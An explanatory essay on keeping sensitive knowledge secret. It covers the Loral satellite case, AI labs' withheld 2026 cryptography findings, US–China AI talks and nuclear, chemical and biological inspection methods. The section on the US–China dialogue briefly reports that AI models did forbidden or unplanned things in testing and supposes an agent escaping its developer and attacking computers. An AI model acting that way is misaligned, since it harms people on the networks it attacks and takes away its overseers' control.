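Controlling the model may not be enough, because an employee can learn controlled information from its answers. Homeland Security Newswire points out that testing whether an unreleased model can help with chemical or biological weapons might reveal such information to the tester. The article recommends that the government publish rules for vetting foreign staff according to the sensitivity of their work.

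Checking people according to what they can access seems better than a ban by nationality. Someone who tests a model's answers about pathogens or can copy its weights needs more checking than someone who designs its user interface, even if both are American. A ban would also deprive the companies of researchers, some of whom would go to work for competitors abroad.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

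China developed its Long March rockets from the missile programme that Qian led. In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let these rockets launch American-built satellites. The United States was short of rockets after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and Chinese launches were cheap. But satellite engineers have to work closely with the rocket's builders, telling them the satellite's weight, how it attaches, and how much shaking it can stand. They must not help the builders improve the rocket, because much of what makes a rocket reliable also makes a missile reliable.

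A technology control plan sets out what the engineers may discuss and how they must guard the satellite. Launch monitors from the US Defense Department enforce the plan by sitting in on technical meetings, reading documents before the company hands them over, and watching who gets near the satellite at the launch site. If engineers discussing how to attach the satellite start discussing how to fix the rocket, a monitor can stop them.

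On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral, veered off course just after lift-off and crashed into a hillside. China reported six deaths, though some foreign observers suspected many more. Insurers refused to cover the next launch until independent experts had reviewed China's explanation of the crash. A Loral engineer chaired the review, which included engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker with launches booked.

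Chinese engineers had traced the crash to one part of the rocket's guidance system. The reviewers told them that this explanation did not fully fit the flight data and suggested examining another part. No launch monitor attended the meetings, and in May 1996 Loral sent the Chinese a draft report before any American agency had cleared it. The Chinese later concluded that the fault was in the part the reviewers had suggested.

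A Defense Department assessment in 1997 found that the review had harmed national security. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox agreed, and added that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies investigate a failure, which would help them with future problems. The companies replied that they had only been trying to make launches safe. It is hard to know how much the advice helped. Long March rockets became much more reliable after 1996, but China also improved its own quality control and might well have found the fault anyway.

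Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million, including $6 million to improve its own compliance. In 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million over this and an earlier failure. Congress had already gone much further with a 1998 law that moved all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list, which the State Department runs and which also covers weapons. The law also required monitors at foreign launches and put crash investigations under the same controls.

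American companies then needed a State Department licence to sell even minor satellite parts to close allies. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites built without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. The main American aerospace trade association estimated that the rules cost US manufacturers $21 billion in sales between 1999 and 2009. The figure is disputed because demand for satellites slumped after the telecommunications boom ended and European manufacturers were improving anyway.

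In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites could safely come off the munitions list. In January 2013 Congress gave the President the power to move them, and the new rules followed in 2014. Exports to China and launches on Chinese rockets remained banned.

China had learned about its rocket from advice, not from the satellite. The 1998 law addressed this directly by requiring monitors and control of crash investigations. Its restrictions on selling satellite parts to Europe did much less to prevent such learning and probably cost more.

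### The cryptography findings of late 2026

AI companies now have to decide what to do when a model discovers something dangerous by itself. In late 2026 this happened in cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. RSA, which banks and websites use widely, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but working out the primes from their product is extremely slow. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly, so the US standards agency NIST has issued post-quantum standards based on other problems. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

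Anthropic published a theoretical attack on these lattice standards on 30 November. Days later it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in other cryptography, reported them to the government and kept them secret.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found with | Unreleased Anthropic models | Unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models, separately |
| Made public | 30 November | 2 December by the government; 5 December by the companies |
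| What they affect | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory | Some cryptography now in use, which the companies have not named |
| Details | Published in full | Withheld |
| Danger now | None, according to outside cryptographers | Not immediate, according to the companies and the government |

One of the four lattice papers describes a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is faster than earlier ones only when the keys are far larger than anyone uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, the best known attack on a key of size n takes 2^(0.3n) operations and a new attack takes 2^(0.1n + 1000). The new attack is faster only if n is above 5,000. If real keys have a size of 1,000, the old attack takes 2^300 operations and the new one takes 2^1100.

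A new panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, saw the papers before publication. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel estimated the attack would take far more than 2^1000 (about 10^301) operations, even against the weakest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Other researchers may improve the attack, and the panel considers it an open question whether they could ever make it practical.

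Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes keys smaller. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure. A computer has checked the proofs, but Martin reports that only AI models had compared the formal statements it checked with the papers' claims.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had found the undisclosed weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates. They also say they are strengthening their safeguards so that their models don't help anyone else develop such attacks.

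The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the older methods those standards are meant to replace, but the companies have not confirmed it. Both companies had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but now plan to do so by the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to replace it in their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. The companies therefore seem to think the older methods will become unsafe sooner than the government had planned for, even if nobody can attack them today.

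### Warnings that seemed to disagree

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the AI discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

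The two warnings are compatible. The NSA was mainly addressing people whose secrets must stay safe for decades, and it believes adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. New encryption can't protect a message that someone has already copied. The joint statement was for the general public, and its wording would still be accurate if a few well-equipped attackers could do limited damage. Neither statement included enough detail for readers to work this out.

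The NSA's technical guidance was also puzzling. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it told operators to remove several methods common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone had broken them. The government had never approved those methods for its most sensitive systems anyway. The guidance also accepted RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if the agency knew of a general way to break RSA.

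By then rumours had been circulating for two weeks. Scott Aaronson, a prominent quantum computing researcher, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of an AI company keeping secret a fast way to break RSA, though he didn't know how far to believe them. He later crossed the comment out. Elon Musk said he had heard the same from a few people. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague posts by AI company employees among the clues. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that people also saw evidence in a small edit by the organiser of an MIT workshop, who changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion".

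The rumours had real effects. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim about RSA and that Anthropic's share price rose 15 per cent. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply after the official warnings, and they quote an American official saying that people didn't have to hoard food.

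Critics blamed the companies' silence. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there had been little reason to keep the lattice result secret for so long, because it had no immediate effect on security.

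Murray is probably right about the lattice papers, although the outside panel needed some time to assess them. The companies had a better reason to keep quiet about the other findings, but their silence on one subject made it harder to speak about the other. If a company denies a rumour about RSA and then refuses to comment on one about another method, people will draw conclusions from the refusal. The companies could have avoided some of this by agreeing with the government on a date for the public warning and by telling staff not to hint at unpublished results.

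### How long a mathematical secret can last

Cryptographers have kept this kind of secret before. In the 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. Its designers discovered a powerful method of attack and made the cipher resistant to it, but kept the method secret at the NSA's request. The cipher protected users from an attack they didn't know about until academic researchers published the method around 1990, about sixteen years after IBM found it.

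Today's companies are trying something similar by recommending the replacement without disclosing the weakness. They are unlikely to keep it secret for sixteen years, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months and other developers are building similar models. Rivals can also infer from the warning that there is something to find. The companies acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

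The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* argues that a mathematical secret is also more dangerous than a bomb design once it gets out, because knowing it is almost enough to use it. This is too strong as a general rule, since an attack can still need a great deal of computing. In September, an Anthropic engineer and Claude helped to break an RSA challenge with a much shorter, 896-bit key, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. But a government or a large company already has such chips, so the comparison is right about the rivals who matter most.

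No law like the one on restricted data covers cryptography, and the companies describe their dealings with the government as consultation. The arrangement depends on a few companies continuing to cooperate, which is easier while they expect to replace their own systems before anyone else finds the weaknesses. The NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries haven't fixed. Outsiders have to trust that it is not delaying disclosure for that reason.

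### What the United States and China can tell each other

Some knowledge is worth sharing with a rival. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. He reports no commitment to exchange particular safety tests or their results, although the dialogue could include them.

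The United States and the Soviet Union made a more specific agreement in 1971, to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could also name the events that require notice, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control and attacking computers in the other country. Such a clause would already be useful. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported models doing things during testing that their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

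Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. The new understanding covers far more decisions, and no text defines what counts as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI unless governments define which decisions people must make.

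The satellite case suggests a limit on what to share about safety. Loral and Hughes got into trouble for diagnosing a fault in China's rocket. If American engineers explained why a Chinese model kept ignoring its instructions, they might make it safer, but they would also make it more useful, including to the Chinese military. Much research on making AI reliable has this problem. Describing one's own accident reveals less. An American company whose agent had escaped could tell China what the agent was doing, which computers it had attacked and how to block it, without revealing how the company had trained it.

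Some parts of testing are safer to share than others. The two countries could agree on how to keep a model off the internet during a test, or on what result should make a developer stop. They would have more reason to withhold the questions in a biological weapons test and the model's answers, which could themselves be dangerous.

Even a device meant only for safety can reveal sensitive information. After 2001, American officials considered giving Pakistan the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They decided against it, partly because Pakistan might learn too much about American weapons from the locks. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch. AI safety software from a rival would raise the same suspicion, so rival countries may find it easier to exchange written procedures that each can carry out with its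 own tools.

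## Inspecting a sensitive plant without revealing its secrets

Someone usually has to visit a plant to find out whether a country's rival is keeping a promise, because exchanging written procedures doesn't show this. An inspector at an enrichment plant needs to learn only whether it is making uranium for bombs, but may see enough to help a rival copy the plant.

Governments have agreed on rules meant to protect secrets during inspections of centrifuge halls and chemical plants, but failed to agree on rules for biological laboratories. They have also negotiated over inspecting nuclear warheads. Physicists have found ways to check warheads without looking inside, but no treaty uses these methods yet.

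### Two hours to open the centrifuge hall

In the 1970s, inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, asked to enter Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, but the operators would only let them work outside. Demetrius Perricos, a veteran IAEA inspector, recalls the argument in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American national laboratory. He says that from outside, the inspectors could not give any assurance that the plant wasn't enriching uranium to a higher level.

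From outside, inspectors could weigh the cylinders of uranium that arrived and left. This might expose an operator who diverted declared uranium, but not one who secretly brought in extra uranium and enriched it to weapons grade. The owners also had reason to protect their designs, since A. Q. Khan had left with Urenco's in 1975.

Disputes of this kind delayed a standard approach for more than ten years, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history based on government papers. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began working on one with the IAEA and Euratom. According to *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009), they wanted effective checks that gave inspectors as little sensitive technology as possible and cost operators and inspectors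 little. They agreed that secret production of highly enriched uranium was a greater danger than the theft of reactor fuel, so inspectors could concentrate on looking for highly enriched uranium.

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American paper for the project, narrows 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes to ten strategies for a plant then under construction in Ohio. An inspector in the hall might notice an undeclared point for feeding in uranium, a hidden stock, or rearranged pipes. The team also considered keeping the inspector outside while plant staff carried a sealed instrument round the hall. But the inspector would then have to check from a distance where the instrument was and whether staff were using it properly, which the team doubted was practical.

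Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that, after two and a half years, the project chose what it called limited-frequency unannounced access.

| Issue | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who enters | International inspectors, escorted by plant staff |
| Notice | No advance warning; entry to the hall within two hours of the request |
| Frequency | About 4 to 12 visits a year, at random times |
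| Route | Agreed beforehand for each plant |
| What inspectors check | Pipework against the declared design, seals, radiation from pipes |
| What stays hidden | The insides of the centrifuges and the workshops that assemble them |

The two-hour limit was a compromise. Laughter explains that it gave operators enough time to protect commercial secrets but not enough to remove all evidence of illicit work. In two hours, staff can cover an open machine or put away drawings, but they would have much more trouble reconnecting the pipes of a cascade (a linked group of centrifuges) and getting rid of the uranium it had enriched.

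*Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology* (Swindle, 1985) describes an instrument that measures gamma rays from the pipes carrying uranium gas to and from a cascade. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so their intensity indicates how much of it is in the pipe. An inspector who also knows the total amount of uranium in the pipe can calculate the enrichment.

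The inspector only needs to know whether the uranium is enriched above 20 per cent, the boundary for highly enriched uranium. Reactor fuel is usually enriched to 5 per cent or less, so a rough measurement is enough to distinguish the two. A precise one might reveal something about how well the plant performs, which the operator is entitled to keep private.

The operators accepted these visits because they could keep the design of their machines secret and knew in advance what an inspector would do. The inspectors accepted the arrangement because they could enter the hall at times the operator could not predict. Britain and the United States also committed themselves to the approach, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require them to accept safeguards because they had nuclear weapons. Otherwise, Dutch and German plants would have carried a burden that their competitors avoided.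 The governments agreed on what an inspector would do in the hall, but they never settled a deeper disagreement over whether safeguards should look for undeclared activity at all.

Countries that joined the industry later wanted their own inspection terms. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new Resende plant behind panels, and the IAEA objected. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the machines but not the machines themselves. This was less than the IAEA wanted, but it covered the places where an operator would have to make changes to produce highly enriched uranium.

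The growth of the industry has been a harder problem. A report from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory describes a reference plant with eight sections of ten cascades each and a capacity of 4 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, or about 500,000 per section. It takes roughly 5,000 units to produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, the approximate amount from which the making of one bomb cannot be excluded. An operator who reconfigured one section could therefore have enough for a bomb within days, so monthly inspections could come too late. Since the 1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces for uranium dust, because a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle and an operator can't easily remove every particle in two hours.

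### Managed access at chemical plants

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, can expose a wider range of secrets. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared plants. According to the US Office of Justice Programs, a member can also demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member country, declared or not. The suspected site might be a radar factory or an intelligence office, with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

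The OPCW gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives in the country. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival and let it in within 108 hours. During that time the two sides negotiate over access, while the inspectors watch the exits for vehicles that might be removing evidence. The OPCW's governing council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to stop it within 12 hours.

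Once the team is inside, the host can use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect its secrets. It can put away papers, switch off computer screens and cover sensitive equipment, which the treaty calls shrouding. It can also ask the inspectors to look at only a set number of rooms. The inspectors pick the rooms, so the host can't direct them to the harmless ones.

The treaty text quoted by IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute, gives the host the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. If the host covers a large tank, for example, it must still show that the tank isn't full of nerve agent. It might lift part of the cover or let one inspector look in from the doorway.

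Chemical samples need separate rules because a full analysis could reveal a company's recipe. The host may limit the analysis to checking whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The inspectors' instrument separates the sample into its components and compares each with a library of known chemicals. In restricted mode, the software reports matches with these chemicals and hides everything else.

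This protects the recipe but could miss a weapon that isn't on the lists. The Novichok nerve agents were not added to the lists until 2020, two years after one of them poisoned five people in England. A test for listed chemicals is therefore limited by what governments know about what a violator might make.

The treaty also restricts how information is handled after a visit. The OPCW classifies it by sensitivity and gives staff only what they need for their work. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW, and a commission hears disputes about leaks. Covering a machine is better protection than these rules, because an inspector who has seen it could still disclose what it looked like, even though they can be punished for leaking.

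Hosts were willing to try this partly because they had practised. In the late 1980s Britain ran trial challenge inspections at its own military sites, and other countries held trial inspections at chemical plants. The military trials helped persuade officials that a host could answer a question about chemical weapons without revealing its other secrets.

No country had requested a real challenge inspection by 2021. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not request one. A country that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and it risks making the suspect look innocent if inspectors find nothing. Members have often had milder options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, says the OPCW has dealt successfully with a range of shortcomings through measures such as informal clarification and technical help.

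The right to demand an inspection may still deter violations, but nobody can measure how much. Some hosts have also weakened that right in advance. A 1998 American law lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Other countries can use national security as an excuse too if the United States ever asks to inspect them.

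### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In the 1990s a group of government experts concluded that it could be strengthened, and in 1995 members began to negotiate a binding protocol, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise. Under it, members would declare relevant sites, accept visits to some of them, and face investigations if others accused them of cheating. About fifty countries wanted to finish the talks, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

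On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could make it acceptable. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) bases much of its case on the difference between chemistry and biology. The direct ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants, and inspectors who find an undeclared one have a reason to ask questions. But almost any biological facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Visits would reach a small and nearly random selection, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

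He also thought managed access would not protect biotechnology companies, because their secrets can look ordinary. For example, a competitor may learn from a plant's total capacity how large a market the company expects, and from the arrangement of standard equipment why its costs are low. A company would have to cover so much that it might look guilty, and it still could not be sure what visitors had inferred.

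Biodefence raised a further problem, because a government that declares all its research on defence against germs may show an enemy where the defence is weak. The *New York Times* reported in September 2001 that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. The government said this work was defensive. Another country's inspectors might well have disagreed, with good reason, because the same equipment could have been used in an attack.

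Supporters of the protocol were furious. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) replied with a paper titled *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments*. Supporters wanted the protocol to make governments doubt that they could hide a weapons programme, though they did not expect a visit to catch a violator in the act. A government that had to declare its sites, answer visitors' questions and risk an investigation would have more chances to contradict itself.

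Several countries had also held trial visits during the 1990s, including at vaccine and pharmaceutical plants, and reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. This is good evidence against Mahley's point about trade secrets. It is weaker evidence on whether inspectors would catch cheating, since the hosts were volunteers with no cheating to hide.

UN inspectors in Iraq learned that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, in a single year, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive biological programme. Mahley's claim that even the most intrusive inspections would not produce useful information therefore seems too strong. But the Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and no government would accept inspectors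 with such powers in an ordinary treaty.

The protocol might have failed even without the American rejection. Mahley quotes one delegation as wanting to delete all references to commercial secrets, and also quotes a demand that members abolish their separate export controls. The United States would have resisted both. Rissanen (2001) reports in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* that the other countries decided not to finish an agreement without the United States.

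### Information barriers and the Trilateral Initiative

In the 1990s the United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads and wanted to show that the plutonium would not go into new ones. They could not put it under ordinary IAEA safeguards, because inspectors would record its mass and composition. Those figures are secret for a warhead component. Revealing them could also help another country design a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to give such help.

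Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes how the two countries and the IAEA worked on this from 1996 to 2002. Their technical teams designed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Suppose the question is whether a sealed container holds at least two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. A gamma-ray detector measures the proportions of two kinds of plutonium, 239 and 240. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little of the second. A neutron counter then estimates the mass of plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split by themselves and release neutrons in bursts. A computer inside the barrier combines the measurements:

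total plutonium ≈ mass of plutonium-240 ÷ plutonium-240's share of the total

If the container holds 0.15 kilograms of plutonium-240, which is 6 per cent of the plutonium, the total is 2.5 kilograms. The inspector never sees these numbers, only a green or red light. The light is green here because the total is above two kilograms and the plutonium is weapons-grade. If either test failed, it would be red.

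The host has to trust that the device won't record or transmit the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that it won't pass an empty box. Each side would like to build the device itself, but neither would trust one that the other had built in private. Once the device has measured a warhead component, the host also won't let the inspector take the device home and open it.

The two sides can do most of the checking of the measuring device before using it on a secret object. The device has an open mode, in which both sides can see the full measurement of an unclassified piece of plutonium, and a secure mode, which shows only its indicator lights. The two sides can also build several copies and let the inspector choose one at random to take apart and another to use. Some doubt remains because the unclassified samples may be quite unlike the secret object.

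By 2001 the parties had also negotiated a model legal agreement, which Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, thinks could still serve as a basis for new ones. But new governments in Washington and Moscow decided, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a working prototype in 2009. The initiative is good evidence that rival laboratories can design such a device together, but the IAEA never got to use the device on the plutonium it was meant for.

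### Comparing warheads without learning their design

A barrier that tests for two kilograms of plutonium can't distinguish a warhead from a lump of plutonium in a box. This did not matter much for the Trilateral Initiative, whose purpose was to take plutonium out of military use, but under a treaty that limited warheads, a country could hand over boxed plutonium for dismantlement and keep the real weapons.

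Inspectors could instead compare each warhead with a template, which is a warhead they already believe to be genuine. They might choose the template at random from the weapons on deployed missiles, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) relies on this kind of selection. The inspectors must then check whether another warhead matches the template without learning what either contains.

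Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It adapts the zero-knowledge proof from computer science, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, Alice has two cups, each with 37 marbles, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him the number. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, and then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both, and since he already knew Alice was aiming for 100, he learns only that the cups held equal numbers.

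Alice might try to cheat with cups of 37 and 30 by putting 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other. This works only if Bob pairs them as she hopes, so he has a one in two chance of catching her. If they repeat the test n times with fresh buckets and Bob chooses at random each time, her chance of getting away with it is

(1/2)ⁿ

A cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of passing one round and about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, instead describes a single successful test as a 50 per cent probability that the objects are identical. That probability also depends on how likely the inspector thought cheating was beforehand.

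In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles. The host fires a beam of them through the warhead at a grid of detectors, and dense parts let fewer through. If the template lets t neutrons reach a detector, the host secretly loads that detector beforehand with M − t counts, where M is a total that both sides know. A second warhead that lets c neutrons through gives

final count = (M − t) + c

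If the warheads are the same, c equals t and the count is about M everywhere, so the image is flat and shows nothing of the design. Suppose M is 1,000 and the template lets 300 neutrons through at one point, so the host preloads 700. A fake that lets 450 through would bring the count to 1,150. Random variation is only about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), so the extra 150 would stand out. The preloaded counts must vary randomly in the same way as real ones, or the amount of variation at each point could reveal part of the hidden picture.

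The inspector must never see a detector between loading and use, because a loaded detector holds a negative of the template, from which anyone could work out the original. The inspector also has to choose at random which loaded detectors go with which warhead, as Bob does with the buckets, or the host could load a special set to match a fake. A mismatch reveals some information, because the image shows where the two objects differ. A dishonest host has no right to complain about that, but an honest host could also cause a mismatch by presenting an older version of the same warhead or loading the detectors badly.

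*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a laboratory test of the method on steel and aluminium cubes in different arrangements. The detectors contained droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors had no electronics that either side could suspect the other of tampering with.

The 2019 experiment used a different technique. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at its own set of energies, so a neutron beam can show what an object is made of as well as its shape. The host puts a secret filter between the object and the detector, so the inspector can measure only the combined effect of the two. If the template and the candidate give statistically matching results with the same filter, from several angles, the inspector accepts the candidate as genuine. The combined measurement might still reveal an upper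 limit on how much of a material the warhead contains, so the host has to choose the filter carefully. The test used a simple filter and a single detector element, far less than a treaty would need.

### Why some hosts agreed and others refused

Inspectors under both the centrifuge and chemical agreements had a fairly narrow question to answer and a recognisable sign of a violation to look for, such as uranium enriched above 20 per cent or a listed nerve agent. In biology, the question was usually what a laboratory intended to do with ordinary equipment. The growth medium in Iraq suggests that the quantity of material can sometimes reveal a weapons programme, but a small programme might use no more than a vaccine factory does.

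Countries also have to share the risks of inspection reasonably evenly. All six centrifuge countries had designs to protect, and each could expect its competitors to receive the same visits. In the biological talks, Mahley said that the United States had more national security interests directly at risk than any other participant, because it had described the largest biodefence programme. A country with more at risk than the others is likely to reject rules even if they apply equally to everyone.

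Rehearsing an inspection can change a host's estimate of the risk. Officials who have watched a trial team walk through their plant know what the team noticed and what they need to cover next time. In Britain, Urenco has been turning a retired centrifuge plant at Capenhurst into a place where the IAEA can test instruments and train inspectors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* calls it the only facility of its kind. Inspectors can make mistakes there without exposing a working plant, and operators can find out what a new instrument reveals before agreeing to its use.

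None of this is enough if governments lose interest. The Trilateral Initiative had a narrow question, a measurable answer, two countries with similar secrets and years of joint technical work, but it still ended when the two countries' leaders changed. The Hexapartite countries had a more practical reason to finish, because they wanted to build and run centrifuge plants and the dispute over inspections was hindering them.

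## Matching inspection effort to risk

The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors for more than 1,300 sites, so it can't check everything. It decides which sites to visit, how often, and how much to check at each one based on how much nuclear material a bomb needs, how quickly a state could turn that material into a bomb, and how large a risk of missing a diversion it will accept. Lawmakers have also begun to scale AI developers' duties to risk, but they use much cruder measures.

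### How much material, and how soon

The basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium it counts only the uranium-235, and sets the quantity at 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. The low-enriched figure is higher because a state would have to enrich the uranium further and would lose some of the uranium-235 in the process.

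The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built the workshops and tested everything else. These estimates help set a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
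| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A fully prepared state could therefore make bomb parts from stolen plutonium metal before the next monthly inspection. The quantities are also less cautious than they look. They allow for losses in manufacturing, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut the quantities to an eighth. Member states would then have had to pay for far more inspections, and plant operators would have had to accept them.

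### How many items to check

Suppose a fuel factory stores 1,000 containers, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. An operator who wants 75 kg has to empty at least 15 of them and disguise the loss. If inspectors check n of the N containers at random, their chance of missing any one false container is 1 − n/N, and their chance of missing all d false containers is about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors set this equal to b, the chance of failure they will accept, and solve for n:

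n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

For a 90 per cent chance of detection, b is 0.1 and n is 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/15)), or 142.3, which the inspectors round up to 143. For a 50 per cent chance they need 46 checks, about a third as many.

The rule also directs more effort towards more dangerous material. The next table again assumes 1,000 containers holding 5 kg each, and changes only the material.

| Contents | Containers to falsify (d) | Checks for 90% | Checks for 50% |
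|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 15 | 143 | 46 |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 5 | 370 | 130 |
| Plutonium | 2 | 684 | 293 |

Krieger and Burr, two IAEA specialists, point out in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the rule approximates an exact formula. The approximation makes little difference here, since the exact chance of detection with 143 checks is 90.3 per cent.

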